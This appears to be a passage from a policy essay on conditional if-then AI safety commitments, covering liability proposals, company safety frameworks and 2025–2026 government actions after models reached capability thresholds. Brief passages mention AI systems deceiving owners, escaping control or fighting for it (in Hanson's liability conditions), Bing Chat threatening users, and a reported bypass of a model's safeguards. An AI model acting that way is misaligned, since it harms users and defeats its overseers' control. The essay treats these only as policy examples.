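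The scholars proposed that researchers and policymakers write a blueprint matching conditions to responses. A condition might be a particular ability in a model or a harm that had already occurred. People who disagreed about how much AI would raise the risk of large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it did. METR had made much the same argument a year earlier. The scholars did not add that the plan would place little burden on doubters. They thought much riskier models were likely in the near future and did not expect the conditions to stay unmet. They wanted an early-warning system to catch dangerous abilities before models crossed "predefined red lines".

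They mostly accepted research and disclosure. They set four milestones: a list of risks, research on AI's marginal risk for each, a list of possible policies, and the blueprint itself. They left the blueprint blank, so endorsing it did not commit anyone to a particular safeguard or pause.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, called the milestones "extremely easy to agree with" but too vague to carry out. The scholars' first milestone was a list of AI risks, but a large public database of risks already existed, and it was unclear why that wasn't enough. Someone who wanted to delay regulation could therefore support the plan indefinitely. They also objected that five of the seventeen scholars had not disclosed ties to companies. Li had co-founded a start-up, and Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. The scholars later added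 a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

Casper and colleagues argued more persuasively that if companies hold the evidence and need not share it, a government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may wait a long time. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the cause. A blueprint of conditions is also little use if nobody outside the company can tell whether a model meets them. A clean record doesn't prove much either, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

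They also quoted Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI. This has the form of a conditional rule, but it doesn't set a level of risk that would trigger new regulation. Accepting such a condition doesn't commit a skeptic to anything, since no one could show that a model had met it.

All seventeen scholars wrote about the subject again in July 2025 with three new colleagues, two of whom had led the California policy report with Li. They replaced the milestones with steps governments could take immediately, such as requiring large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers from legal action. They declared their company ties this time, and warned that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had exploited uncertainty to prevent action. They now gave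 the conditional idea only a few sentences. They noted that if-then protocols already guide fiscal, climate and disaster policy, and let people who disagree about when evidence will appear work together on the response. As in 2024, they supported the idea because it would help people cooperate, and they made no claim about cost.

### Rules that apply from the start

In November 2025, Narayanan reached a more specific agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. He and Kapoor wrote the Asterisk article with three members of the AI Futures Project, who had written *AI 2027*. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers to have stronger protection. They also agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of data centers, nuclear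 weapons or government decisions.

None of these measures depends on a model reaching a capability threshold. Both sides considered many such policies sensible "in any possible future world". Of the items in the earlier cost estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the evaluations and paperwork but did not agree to a pause. They accepted milder duties that would start at once, rather than the severe consequence that the designers had expected doubters to accept in the belief that it would never come.

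One condition in the essay would loosen a rule. The *AI 2027* group thought it might make sense to let AI systems make important decisions after someone had rigorously shown that they were aligned or adequately controlled.

Narayanan and Kapoor came close to naming a trigger for changing their minds. They conceded that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, AI could do virtually everything top human experts can. They had also written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. These statements largely meet Transformer's challenge to skeptics, but they did not say what governments should do if the evidence appeared.

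Both groups expected that AI would be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That part of their shared forecast has already failed. In October 2026, OpenAI posted a model's solutions or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems. The two groups had attached no policy to the forecast, so its failure does not trigger any action under their agreement.

### Hanson's liability rule

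The economist Robin Hanson gave almost exactly the predicted reason, but for a different kind of rule. In *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023), published before Anthropic's first policy, he described himself as less worried than some people about extreme near-term disaster. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson did not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of this risk, including his own, so he looked for a rule that would bring large benefits if the danger was real but "impose low costs if foom risk is low".

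He reasoned that for every such catastrophe there should be many near misses, in which an AI tries to hide its plans and fails, or escapes but lacks the ability to do great damage. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also work to prevent the worst case. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove that the owner had been careless. The damages would be

D = (A + H) × F^N

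where

- H is the harm to the victims;
- A is a fixed extra amount;
- F is a number greater than 1;
- N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm, among them self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, and fighting the owner for control.

Hanson left the values of A and F open. Suppose the harm is $10 million and A is $1 million.

| Conditions that contributed (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
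|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 2 | $44 million | $99 million |
| 5 | $352 million | $2.7 billion |
| 8 | $2.8 billion | $72 billion |

A company pays no damages if its AI never causes such harm. Nobody has to judge in advance whether a model is dangerous, which removes most of the problem of false triggers. A libertarian might still worry that penalties will ratchet up, because raising F from 2 to 3 multiplies the largest penalty by more than 25.

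The rule would also cost AI owners money before any harm occurred, because Hanson wanted those at substantial risk of liability to carry insurance. A blogger who replied in June 2023, also under the title *Foom Liability*, at first took the proposal for a near-total ban on advanced AI. On reflection, the blogger preferred it to a pause and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damages. An insurer that put the yearly chance of a $100 billion claim at one in 10,000 would have to charge at least $10 million a year, or $100 million if it put the chance at one in 1,000. A skeptic would therefore pay low premiums only if insurers also thought the risk was low.

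Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said of Hanson's rule that he could "see it actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. A doubter and a pessimist could both support the rule, which is the kind of agreement METR later hoped for. But Hanson's rule requires a payment after harm has happened, whereas an if-then commitment would require a safeguard. When SB 1047 included liability, other critics, such as Li and Ng, made it one of their main objections.

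### Buterin's pause switch

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is an optimist about technology but not a risk skeptic. He wants to speed up defensive technologies such as vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he wrote that if AI risk was high and superintelligence might be only five years away, he would first support liability rules, ideally for the people who use AI. He would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, but only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

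Buterin suggested that industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. He thought that until an emergency came, "merely having the capability to soft-pause would cause little harm to developers".

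That is close to the designers' argument about cost, but it comes from someone who thought the world might need the switch. A skeptic would also have to consider false triggers. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing, and a mistake would do enormous damage.

Buterin tried to limit the scheme's spread. He expected the nuisance of a weekly online check to discourage anyone from extending it to home computers. He also saw the scheme as a stopgap, because he thought that within five years a laptop could probably do what only a supercomputer can do today.

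He rejected the claim that SB 1047 threatened open source, because its cost threshold exempted all but the most powerful models. But he thought the bill was tied too closely to the technology of its time. DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

### Why Ball changed his mind

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 a year later. He co-wrote a proposal to regulate large developers instead of models, and spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan. He called himself a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

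Ball's explanation was nearly the reverse of the predicted one. Within about a month of the August 2024 amendments, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Ball tried it and thought it changed the situation significantly. He concluded that superhuman coding or mathematics was well within sight, and he believed that stronger versions of such models could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory.

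He also said that the amendments had already brought him closer to SB 1047, and that he and people in AI safety had come to understand one another better. SB 53 was also much milder than SB 1047, so he was mainly accepting disclosure. It kept a compute threshold, which he still disliked.

Ball thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity on its own, but he takes misuse seriously. He mocked the idea of relying on liability law if a terrorist causes a pandemic, saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. His main reservation about stronger rules is that a law written too early might fit the wrong kind of AI. Future AI might learn new skills by updating its own weights as it works, or it might only get a much larger working memory, and Ball thinks these would need quite different rules. He would bet his own money on his forecasts but wants much more confidence before basing policy on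 them.

Ball became more willing to accept a conditional rule as he came to think the danger more likely. If expected cost had been his main concern, he should have become less willing. LeCun, who remained confident that the danger was remote, fought SB 1047 fiercely. Two people are not much evidence, but both cases suggest that people support safeguards when they expect to need them.

### The low-regret argument

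In August 2026, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues made the cost argument explicitly in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The economics writer Noah Smith published the piece as a guest post, so it isn't evidence of his own views.

Fist and Khan were unsure how dangerous it would be for AI to automate AI research, and whether slowing that automation would do more good than harm. They therefore required every recommendation to "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits", even if automated research and its risks proved unlikely. They also ruled out any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

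Fist and colleagues recommended that CAISI, the federal testing body, write guidelines that include if-then commitments. If a model crossed a risk threshold, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power away from automating AI research and toward safety work, defenses and wider use of existing AI. This is gentler than a pause, and crossing the threshold would start a discussion without requiring any particular safeguard. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost, since Fist and colleagues wanted CAISI to have at least $84 million a year.

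This proposal is the closest of these to METR's original offer, and it takes account of several later objections. But it came from people who wanted the country to prepare for serious risks, so it doesn't show that skeptics accepted such an offer.

### How Meta worded its thresholds

A company can keep a commitment from restricting it much by choosing a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. Meta is a good test because LeCun was its chief AI scientist when it signed the Seoul pledge and published its first safety framework in February 2025. Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk.

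Because of the word "uniquely", Meta would class a model that made an attack much easier, but not newly possible, only as high risk and withhold it until safeguards had reduced the danger. Meta also limited the framework to outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools, so its model might never meet the definition if another company's could already do the damage. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticized the wording for narrowing the thresholds. A reviewer wrote in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* that the standard for cyberattacks seemed very high. One of Meta's scenarios involved finding and exploiting software flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find.

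If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and test the model again, so the model might no longer meet the threshold. This was a sensible precaution against false triggers, but it also let the company revise a threshold after a model had reached it.

Meta linked its framework to the Seoul pledge and said it wanted to manage catastrophic risk "without unduly hindering innovation". It did not say it expected its thresholds never to be reached. The claim that Meta chose demanding thresholds because its leaders doubted the danger is an inference from the wording.

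The wording has since changed. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version, lowered the thresholds but softened the stated consequences.

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical threshold | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
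| Consequence | Stop development | Continue only if risks are within acceptable levels |
| High threshold | Significant help with a scenario | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Consequence | Do not release | Release only with tested safeguards |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, and loss of control |
| Comparison used to decide whether a danger is new | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |

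The new comparison matters most for a company catching up with its rivals. Under the 2025 wording, a rival's dangerous model could have become one of the "existing tools", so an equally dangerous model from Meta would have added nothing new. The 2026 wording prevents this. The softer consequences may be a smaller change than they seem, because the 2025 version also let Meta resume work after finding adequate safeguards.

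Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had evaluated Muse Spark, which it released in April, under its updated framework. Meta remained interested in open release despite the lower thresholds. In August, it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

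In July 2025, between the two versions, Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. If Meta had accepted conditional rules because it expected them never to matter, it should have had little objection to the conditional parts of the code either. The code's extra paperwork may explain part of the refusal. But Meta also could not rewrite the code whenever it liked, as it could its own framework.

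### Nvidia and xAI

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly criticized talk of AI doom. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set out how the company would handle the most advanced models. They defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the abilities of every existing model, and wrote that Nvidia was not developing any. Under this definition, a company that stays slightly behind the leaders never has a frontier model. Meta's framework also covers models that only match the most advanced ones.

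If Nvidia did build one, the model would receive the highest of five risk ratings. It would then need a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as Nvidia's ethics committee. Engineers could lower the rating by restricting the model to a well-defined use. Simkin and colleagues do not specify a level of dangerous ability at which work must stop.

They did provide a formula that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying numbers for likelihood, severity and observability. Their sample entry for disinformation has a score of 49, which is probably a slip, since no combination of the permitted numbers can produce it.

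Nvidia gave up little by making its commitment, but the stated reason was that the company was not building such models. That reason doesn't show what Nvidia believed about the danger. Nvidia has since joined the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026.

xAI is not a skeptics' company, although its early frameworks were weak. Elon Musk, its founder, has warned of AI catastrophe for years. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework (2025) gave the threshold for a virology test as "X%", with 15% as an example. The August version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), described thresholds that the company "may utilize". To be acceptable for release, a model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. A critic, writing in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called these thresholds "near-meaningless".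 They limit how a model behaves in tests, so a highly capable model could pass if it usually refused.

By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) distinguished between dangerous abilities, vulnerability to misuse, and tendencies such as deceiving users. In June 2026, xAI (2026) cited the safety chapter of the European code.

The wording of a company's safety framework is a poor guide to what its leaders believe about AI risk. Musk feared the danger and Meta's chief scientist dismissed it, yet the early promises from Musk's company were vaguer than Meta's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from all three companies, but only Meta's had the full if-then form.

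Weak commitments are also common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

### How strong is the evidence for the predicted motive?

Of the doubters in these cases, only Hanson stated the predicted reason himself, and he gave it for a liability rule. Other doubters, including some of the open-source advocates who welcomed the NTIA's monitoring plan in 2024, may have reasoned the same way without writing it down. The table ranks the cases from strongest to weakest evidence.

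| Who | What they accepted or proposed | Reason on record | Expected the trigger never to fire? | Evidence for the predicted motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Strict liability and insurance | Low cost if the risk is low | Thought the worst case unlikely | Strong, but the rule applies only after harm |
| Fist and colleagues | Disclosure and if-then guidelines | Low cost even if the risk proves unlikely | No | Explicit reason, but not from doubters |
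| Buterin | Liability, and a pause switch if liability is too weak | Little harm to developers until someone uses the switch | No | Explicit reason, but not from a doubter |
| Nvidia | Risk assessment and committee approval | Not developing frontier models | Not stated | Weak, inferred from its definition |
| Meta | Its own thresholds, with a halt to development in the 2025 version | Seoul pledge; avoiding undue limits on innovation | Not stated | Weak, inferred from its wording; refusal of the European code counts against it |
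| Bommasani and colleagues | Research, disclosure and a future blueprint | Agreement despite different forecasts | No | Very weak |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Disclosure, audits and limits on AI control | Sensible in any future | No trigger agreed | None |
| xAI | Tests and limits on model behavior | Managing significant risks | Not stated | None; its founder feared the danger |
| Ball | Disclosure under SB 53 | Powerful AI looked nearer | No | Points the other way |

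## What happened when models began to reach the thresholds?

Skeptics who accept an if-then commitment because they expect no model to reach its threshold are relying on a forecast that could prove wrong. By the middle of 2026, two companies had added safeguards because a model might have reached a threshold for biological weapons, and one had withheld a model from the public because of its hacking ability. President Trump's administration, which had promised to cut AI regulation, then ordered its agencies to set a capability threshold. Some skeptics dismissed the danger as hype, while others accepted it and argued about how to respond.

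### What did the first triggers cost?

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Danger | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
| Finding or precaution | Precaution | Precaution | Finding |
| Public release | Went ahead with safeguards | Went ahead with safeguards | Withheld; a more heavily guarded version followed nine weeks later |

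Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not determined that the model had reached the threshold for these protections, but its policy at the time also required them if it had not yet shown that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Uncertainty alone could therefore trigger them, so even a skeptic who was sure that the danger was imaginary would have needed tests to prove it.

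Anthropic described the drawbacks of its safeguards only in general terms. It added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It expected them to need "only moderate compute overhead" and to block some harmless questions. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, because the weights are so large that a thief on a slow connection would probably be noticed before finishing.

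OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It released the model with safeguards that included extra monitoring of biology requests. Triggering these commitments placed a real burden on both companies, but a far smaller one than a pause would have.

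Claude Mythos Preview was different because the evidence came before the restriction. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. On 7 April Anthropic released it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that software makers could prepare. Anthropic's framework sets its thresholds mainly for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, so the restriction looks more like a judgment based on the evidence than the application of a rule written in advance.

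It was also more expensive. Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model until 9 June, when it released Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes Fable 5 as the first model of its class that anyone could use. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, a change that it said carried "real costs" with customers.

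The designers of if-then commitments had told doubters that the commitments would require "little beyond running evaluations". That forecast held for less than three years for the companies that built the most capable models. But no company had chosen to make the pause that worried skeptics most.

### Danger, delusion or marketing?

LeCun dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "BS from self-delusion" and argued that smaller, cheaper models could probably do similar things, according to NewsX. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, thought the reaction was overblown. Sacks saw a pattern of strong claims from AI companies.

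LeCun was partly right about the competition. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that by late May, tests by OpenAI and by Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. But GPT-5.5 was not a small, cheap model. If small, cheap models could do the same, that would not be reassuring, because more people would be able to break into software. LeCun's argument works better against the safeguard than against the finding, since restricting one model achieves little when others have the same ability.

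The suspicion of marketing is hard to dismiss entirely, because calling a product too dangerous to sell draws attention to it. A column published by the law firm Paul, Weiss described Mythos as "too powerful for public release" and older ideas as headed for the "dustbin of history". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But its partners found vulnerabilities in critical software, and those are real even if the company also benefited from the attention.

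That spring, Sacks argued that Chinese models and others would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American systems instead of constraining American companies, according to Tech Policy Press. Unlike LeCun, he thus accepted that models were reaching a dangerous level and disputed only what should be done about it. His forecast was good, since by September Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview.

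### The order Trump did not sign

The White House was meanwhile controlling access to Mythos without any written rule. Kahn described press reports that it had cited national security to stop Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, while applying less scrutiny to OpenAI's similar model. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested replacing these improvised decisions with a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to approve medicines, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly criticized the idea.

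The compromise was an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, describe how it failed. Sacks had left his White House post in March but took part in a review of the order, and officials believed he would support it. On the night of 20 May he began raising objections. The next morning he phoned Trump, who cancelled that day's signing ceremony.

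Sacks told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, and that government reviews would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. In Kahn's account, he also worried that a future administration could easily make the voluntary reviews mandatory, and that they would work as a licensing system in practice even before then. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

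Trump gave the race with China as his reason and said he didn't like "certain aspects" of the order, without identifying them. Sacks was not the only influence on him. Some industry officials had asked the White House to cut the review period from 90 days to 14, and several people familiar with the planning said that chief executives invited at short notice could not attend. According to press reports, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also lobbied Trump. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied it and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order.

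The fear of later tightening had some basis. Even a Lawfare commentary that supported the order conceded that a voluntary program "can certainly become a template for a mandatory scheme". It argued that the risk was worth taking because the order was about as modest as a federal intervention in frontier AI could be. The draft already included a clause saying that it did not authorize any mandatory license or permit, as Politico's *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* shows. Anyone who rejected the draft as a path to licensing wanted more protection than a clause in an executive order could give.

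### The if-then rule in the June order

Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It contains only some parts of an if-then commitment.

| Part of an if-then commitment | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Danger | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Capability threshold | A level, set through a classified benchmarking process, at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" |
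| Who judges | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials |
| What follows | The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners |
| Safeguards the developer must have | None |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | None |
| Licensing | The section authorizes no mandatory license, preclearance or permit |

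The "if" depends on a model's capabilities, not on the computation used to train it. The "then" is an invitation to the developer and a requirement that the government help hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government would use the time before a wider release to repair weaknesses, which is close to what Toner wanted from an adaptation buffer. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is too low, too high or applied evenly to rival companies.

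Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before they are deployed. The order came about a week after Sacks wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted by CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. Yet he praised the order, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), calling the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because American companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that Sacks had secured the shorter period, kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and obtained agreement that it would cover only advanced models.

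Sacks also named a trigger, writing that the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities (eg Mythos)" and not to small updates of existing models. Transformer had challenged skeptics in 2024 to say what evidence would justify a restriction. Sacks's trigger was an answer, though for a very light restriction. The order does not use the term "step-change", and the NSA's director can set a different threshold, so the limit depends on what Sacks said officials had agreed in discussion.

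His acceptance fits the earlier cost estimate, though not in the way the designers predicted. They expected a doubter to accept a conditional rule because p, the chance of a true trigger, was close to zero. Sacks accepted one after a model had, by his own description, already reached the level the rule was meant for. M, the cost when the trigger fires, had fallen instead. If a company would spend the last month before release on its own tests anyway, a 30-day government review that month adds almost no delay, while a 90-day review might add two months.

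Both drafts included the disclaimer about licensing, so the new one did little more than the old one to stop a future president from making the reviews mandatory. Either a shorter review made that prospect less alarming to Sacks, or delay had been his more important objection.

Thierer remained critical of the order. Lennett quotes him calling it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and its voluntary character a "continuing fiction". He warned that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including the content it produces.

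### The pause that came from Washington

On 12 June, ten days after the order, government export controls forced Anthropic to shut off its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards.

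The order's clause against licensing did not restrict export control. The clause covers only what its own section authorizes, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under law, including export control. Libertarians had feared that a capability threshold would give officials a way to stop a model, but officials already had that power and used it without reference to any published threshold.

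Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique, as the company then understood it, was to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that in its tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said every model it tested could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

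Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results. Still, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, which would be odd if it had found strong evidence against the results. If the episode counts as a trigger, it was probably a false one. Officials had a sensible worry, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model and a broad enough bypass would have given the public Mythos's abilities, but the report they acted on did not show such a bypass.

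The two sides disagreed less about the model's ability than about how good its safeguards had to be. Karnofsky's original example required that even a determined user "reliably fail". Anthropic now says perfect resistance is probably impossible, and it aims to make narrow bypasses harmless and broad ones very difficult to find. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases by all the leading companies would essentially halt. An if-then commitment that names a safeguard without saying how often it may fail leaves this argument unsettled until a model reaches the threshold.

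Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four parts:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it allows;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

The first of these is marginal risk, the measure skeptics have asked for since 2023. The Amazon report would have scored close to zero on it.

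The suspension lasted 19 days for most users. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in August, or about $3.4 billion every 19 days. Nobody outside the company knows what share of that the two new models would have earned, and customers could still buy its older ones. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its sales, the suspension cost about $340 million, not far from the hypothetical $500 million used earlier as the cost of a triggered pause.

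Some of the burden remained after the controls ended. Although Anthropic considered the reported technique harmless, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a large amount of computing power for their research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the company's plan to sell shares. The promises were voluntary, but Anthropic made them just after the government had shown that it could switch off the company's products. That timing makes Thierer's phrase about a fiction look more accurate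 than it did on 2 June.

Some commentators blamed Anthropic for the episode. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, argued that the company might be wrong about Mythos's dangers and had to accept some responsibility for an overreaction, since it had lobbied hardest for the government to take AI risk seriously. This criticism has some merit, but Anthropic had asked for a power to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. Instead, it received a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The episode supports writing the threshold down more than it supports having no threshold.

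### Does the White House Accord contain a trigger?

The next federal step moved away from thresholds. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". They include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026).

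These are standing controls on companies that build frontier models. An auditor visits whether or not a model can help anyone attack a power grid, and none of the layers becomes stricter when a model reaches a specified capability. A company could add a capability threshold to its internal controls, but the accord's published commitments do not include one. In the cost estimate's terms, the signers accepted a somewhat higher E, the fixed cost of evaluation and paperwork, and no new M. Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed on much the same kind of measure with the *AI 2027* team a year earlier.

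Sacks announced on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and credited Trump's leadership. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. In May, Sacks had objected to a voluntary scheme because it might become mandatory. He praised the accord even though it carried the same risk more openly. Perhaps he minded less because audits don't delay a release.

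Trump's own statements shifted. On 14 September, two weeks before the signing, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At the ceremony he compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In early November he told reporters, according to Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means promises by companies and "regulation" means law, but it is still hard to find in them a belief about how large the danger is.

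The accord was given deadlines on 3 December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first audits may have to rely on whatever each company already promises in its safety framework.

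### A complaint that both sides could sign

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risk, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week.

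The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They included Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed AI doom.

They shared an objection to a company acting against its own warnings. A safety researcher can sign on to that objection because he or she believes the warnings are true and Anthropic is ignoring them. An accelerationist presumably did not regret losing the promise to pause for its own sake. But to someone who never believed the warnings, Anthropic's conduct suggests that the company doesn't believe them either, which is close to what Sacks alleged in 2025 when he accused it of fear-mongering.

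METR had hoped in 2023 that people with opposite forecasts would agree on a rule, but here they agreed in their judgment of the first company to adopt one. The statement doesn't show that any accelerationist now wants thresholds. It may also make a similar bargain harder to reach, because a skeptic who thinks Anthropic broke its word has less reason to trust the next conditional promise.

### Who changed position?

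Sacks changed the most in what he would accept, but his reasons hardly changed. Within twelve days he went from stopping a voluntary review to praising one, and by September he was celebrating outside audits. In May he wanted speed, no licensing and a lead over China, and he judged the June order and the accord by the same criteria. By August he was again attacking the idea of a federal AI agency.

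Neither LeCun nor Thierer saw a reason to reconsider when a model met a trigger. LeCun denied that this showed anything new, and he took the same view of Mythos as he had of SB 1047, that the alarmed people were deluding themselves. Thierer's case had never depended on the danger being unreal, and he distrusted officials as much over a Republican order as he had over Democratic bills.

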